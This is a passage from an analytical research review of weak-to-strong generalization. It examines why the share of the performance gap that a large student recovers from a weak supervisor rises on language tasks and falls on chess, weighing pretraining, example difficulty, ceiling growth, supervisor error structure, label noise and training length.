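Only two directions in the input x matter, β₁ and β₂. The function e has a linear component, so a single training step is enough to detect β₁. The function h has none, which makes β₂ much harder to detect. The supervisor starts from random weights, takes one training step on correct answers and learns only β₁. The student has already learned β₂ in pretraining. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one step on the supervisor's labels, the student has learned β₁ and retained β₂.

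They also warn that too much training on those labels could make the student forget the hard direction. This might explain why some chess students fell below their zero-shot scores. The easy part would be learning to give the best move instead of a typical one, and the hard part would be working out the tactics. But the theorem covers only one training step, concerns the student's weights rather than its accuracy, and doesn't compare students of different sizes.

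Another of their results suggests why size might matter. They consider linear models trained with a ridge penalty, where pretraining has tilted the student towards a direction whose correlation with the correct one is ζ. The tilt lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², so going from 0.4 to 0.8 quadruples the benefit. The student can beat a supervisor whose own penalty is optimal when ζ is high, but not when it is low. If ζ rises quickly with model size on language tasks and slowly on chess, the student's gain over its supervisor would grow faster on language tasks, but nobody has measured ζ for the models in these experiments.

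The evidence supports pretrained ability as one reason recovery is high, but the 2023 chess results contradict the stronger claim that PGR rises whenever that ability grows with student size.

### Whether easy examples teach hard ones

A weak supervisor probably labels easy examples better than hard ones. A large student can recover much of the gap only if what it learns from the easy examples also helps with the hard ones. Burns and colleagues tested this with correct labels, so label errors could not affect the result. On chess, training on easy puzzles didn't raise accuracy on the hardest puzzles above the zero-shot level.

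The results were better on language tasks. In one experiment, the researchers defined an example's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it after training on correct labels. They then trained models on equal-sized sets of examples, each with a different maximum difficulty, and tested them on examples of all difficulties. Harder training examples generally helped, but large models often did well after training only on easy ones. Small models got worse once the training examples became too hard for them.

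In another experiment, GPT-4 compared pairs of questions and judged which was easier. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% did well on the harder questions. In these preliminary results, performance rose more steeply with student size than in the main weak-to-strong experiments.

This difference matches the directions in which PGR changes as the student grows. There is also evidence that easy material holds back large students in particular. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave Qwen3 students an easier set of chess puzzles with weak labels, the smaller students improved and the larger ones got worse.

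The difficulty ratings are not comparable, though. The chess ratings come from people's attempts to solve the puzzles. The language ratings come from GPT-4, which tended to rate long questions as hard, although their extra context may make them easier for a small model. If many language questions rated hard were easy, the students would seem to generalise better than they did. The explanation has some support, but the comparison needs a measure of difficulty that works the same way on both tasks.

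### Growth of the ceiling

OLMo2's chess results show how much a rising ceiling can lower PGR. From the smallest student to the next, the ceiling rose from 37.7% to 52.9% and PGR fell from 67% to 35%. If the ceiling had stayed at 37.7%, the three students' actual scores would have given PGRs of 67%, 92% and 107%.

For Qwen3, the ceiling rose by less than 4 points between the students with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The student's score rose by 11 points, and PGR went from 68% to 95%.

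The table splits the total change in PGR into the effects of student accuracy and of the ceiling, using the formula applied earlier to the invented chess scores. Each row compares the smallest student with the largest or, on ImageNet, the ResNet with the ViT.

| Case | Effect of student's accuracy | Effect of ceiling | Change in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, OLMo2 | +14 | −44 | −30 |
| Chess, Qwen3 | +83 | −35 | +48 |
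| Multiple choice, OLMo2 | +67 | −75 | −8 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 | +78 | −52 | +26 |
| ImageNet | +19 | −35 | −16 |

The rising ceiling lowered PGR in every case. Its effect was the same for Qwen3 on chess as on ImageNet, yet PGR rose by 48 points on chess and fell by 16 on ImageNet. Over the full range of sizes, Qwen3's chess ceiling also rose more than OLMo2's, by 25 points compared with 17. The difference was in the students' own accuracy, which improved more in the cases where PGR rose.

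This effect is only arithmetic and doesn't explain why the larger OLMo2 models used so little of their extra ability when they learned from weak labels. The Qwen3 results contradict ceiling growth as an explanation for the opposite directions.

Some theory predicts that larger students gain more from weak labels whatever the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) show that a student is more likely to beat its supervisor when it approximates the supervisor's "posterior mean", roughly an average that smooths out the supervisor's random variation. For squared error, they give conditions under which making the student larger ensures this approximation. But their result concerns whether a student beats its supervisor, not the share of the gap it recovers (PGR), and it includes no task property that would make PGR rise in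 one case and fall in another.

### Accuracy of the supervisor

Very low supervisor accuracy might keep large students from improving, since labels that are almost always wrong seem to give them little to learn from. In the 2023 chess experiments, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it also fell as student size increased when the supervisor was better.

The 2026 chess results contradict the idea more directly. PGR rose with the Qwen3 supervisor, which solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, and fell with the OLMo2 supervisor, which solved 28.5%. The proof by Wu and Sahai also covers cases where the supervisor does no better than guessing but the student is almost always right.

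The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes may matter more than their number. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple student that matches its labels as closely as its features allow. Such a student copies the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express and filters out the rest. Let E₁ be the part it copies, E₂ the part it filters out, and A its error when trained on correct labels, all measured as average squared errors. Then

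Student's error = A + E₁

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Li and Cai don't vary the student's size, but their formula shows how PGR could rise or fall with it. Measured with errors instead of accuracies,

PGR = (E₂ − A) / (E₁ + E₂ − A)

Extra features can lower A, because the student can express more of the correct answer. They can also move some of the supervisor's error from E₂ to E₁, because the student can express more of the mistakes. Here is an invented example with a supervisor whose error is 5:

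| Student | A | E₁ | E₂ | Student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Large, copies few extra mistakes | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 54% |
| Large, copies many extra mistakes | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 27% |

The two large students have equally accurate supervisors and the same ceiling, but PGR rises for one and falls for the other. The result depends on how the student's new features relate to the supervisor's mistakes. Both the task and the model family could affect that relationship, which would fit the 2026 results.

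It would also be hard to predict. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same supervisor, the same student and identical predictions. Training on the weak labels lowers the error by 3 in one case and raises it by 1 in the other, because the correct answers differ. A researcher could not tell the two cases apart with any amount of unlabeled data, and would need at least some correct labels.

These results apply to students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, which isn't true of a fully finetuned language model. They make it plausible that the structure of the supervisor's errors explains the opposite directions, but this hasn't been tested across student sizes. Low supervisor accuracy alone is a poor explanation.

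### Subjective answers in preference data

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, which could explain why PGR is low and flat in reward modeling. Such disagreement can't explain why PGR falls on chess puzzles as the student grows, because each puzzle has an official answer.

Random disagreement in the test labels shouldn't affect PGR at all. If a share η of the labels on a two-way test is wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of a scores

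a(1 − 2η) + η

If a share η of the test labels is wrong at random, the measured difference between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2η. PGR divides one such difference by another, so the factor cancels out. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 90%. With 20% of the test labels wrong, they score 62%, 65% and 74%, and PGR is 25% with either set of numbers. Real disagreement probably clusters on close comparisons, which models also find hard, so the cancellation won't be exact.

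Random errors in the training labels shouldn't do much lasting harm, because they tend to average out over many examples, as they did in the 2023 experiments with constructed errors. A consistent bias in the supervisor, such as favouring long responses, is more likely to lower recovery, and it can occur whether or not the task is subjective.

The open preference datasets provide a rough test of whether noisier labels reduce recovery. Le and colleagues used three: Anthropic Helpful, which contains simple human choices; HelpSteer3, which contains graded judgments from several people; and UltraFeedback, which contains ratings from GPT-4. Anthropic Helpful is probably the noisiest, and the Llama ceiling was lowest there, at 72.6%. Yet the Llama student recovered 99% of the gap on it, compared with 73% on UltraFeedback and 32% on HelpSteer3. The gaps are only 2 to 5 points wide, so the order isn't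 reliable, but the results show no sign that noisier labels lead to lower recovery.

Subjectivity is a better explanation for why PGR stayed flat. When Wang and colleagues trained preference models on correct labels, the larger models did better on questions with definite answers and on adversarial tests, in which the bad response contained a planted factual error, was off-topic or was incomplete. They were not clearly better at predicting opinions, so the ceiling in reward modeling may barely rise with model size.

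But that only produces a flat PGR if the student's accuracy is flat too, and it can't explain why recovery was so low. Recovery may have been low because preferences are hard to infer from a weak supervisor's labels. This explanation remains possible because generative finetuning raised recovery without telling students which responses the raters chose. The evidence therefore partly supports subjectivity as a reason for the flat trend, but offers little support for it as a reason for the low recovery.

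### Length of training and stopping rule

Long training gives a student more time to learn its supervisor's mistakes. In the 2023 experiments, this did the most harm to students much larger than their supervisors, so long training could make PGR fall with student size where it would otherwise rise. At first sight, the setups fit this explanation, because chess students trained for longer than language students and without early stopping.

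But the measured effects seem too small to explain the opposite directions. On language tasks, the stopping rule that Burns and colleagues used added only about 5 points to PGR compared with training to the end. Leaving it out would probably have made the language curve less steep without reversing it. In reward modeling, even ideal stopping left recovery well below that on language tasks.

The 2026 chess students each made a single pass through the data, and PGR still fell for OLMo2, so a fall doesn't require five passes. Qwen3 also made one pass, so the number of passes alone can't explain why its PGR rose.

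Other details of training can matter more than the stopping rule. On HelpSteer3, Le and colleagues changed only how they trained the Llama student, keeping the task, the weak labels and both models the same:

| Training | Gain over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.71 | 32% |
| Partly undoing the finetuning afterwards | 1.38 | 26% |
| LoRA with half the usual capacity | 1.49 | 28% |
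| Early stopping | 2.47 | 47% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.69 | 51% |
| Penalty on changes to internal activations | 3.57 | 67% |

Each point of accuracy corresponds to about 19 points of PGR here, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The range from 26% to 67% is still wider than the change in PGR across many of the sweeps. This is one of the few experiments that change the training while keeping everything else fixed, but it includes only one student size for each model family, so it can't show whether the same changes would help larger students more.

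Theory suggests that the best length of training depends on the task. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear models that learn the patterns in their data one after another. With each pattern, the student also learns the supervisor's random error in it. This inherited error grows in proportion to k/N, where k is the number of patterns learned and N is the number of examples the supervisor trained on. A student that needs twice as many patterns therefore inherits about twice as much error, unless its supervisor trained on twice as much data.

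If a task depends on few patterns, a student can learn them and stop training before it has copied many of its supervisor's errors. Judging whether a review is positive may depend on few patterns, while choosing a chess move probably requires many more. Training length would then matter more on chess. Burns and colleagues reported no chess results with fewer passes or early stopping, so the effect of training length on the 2023 chess curve is untested, even though the 2026 results rule out training length as a general explanation.
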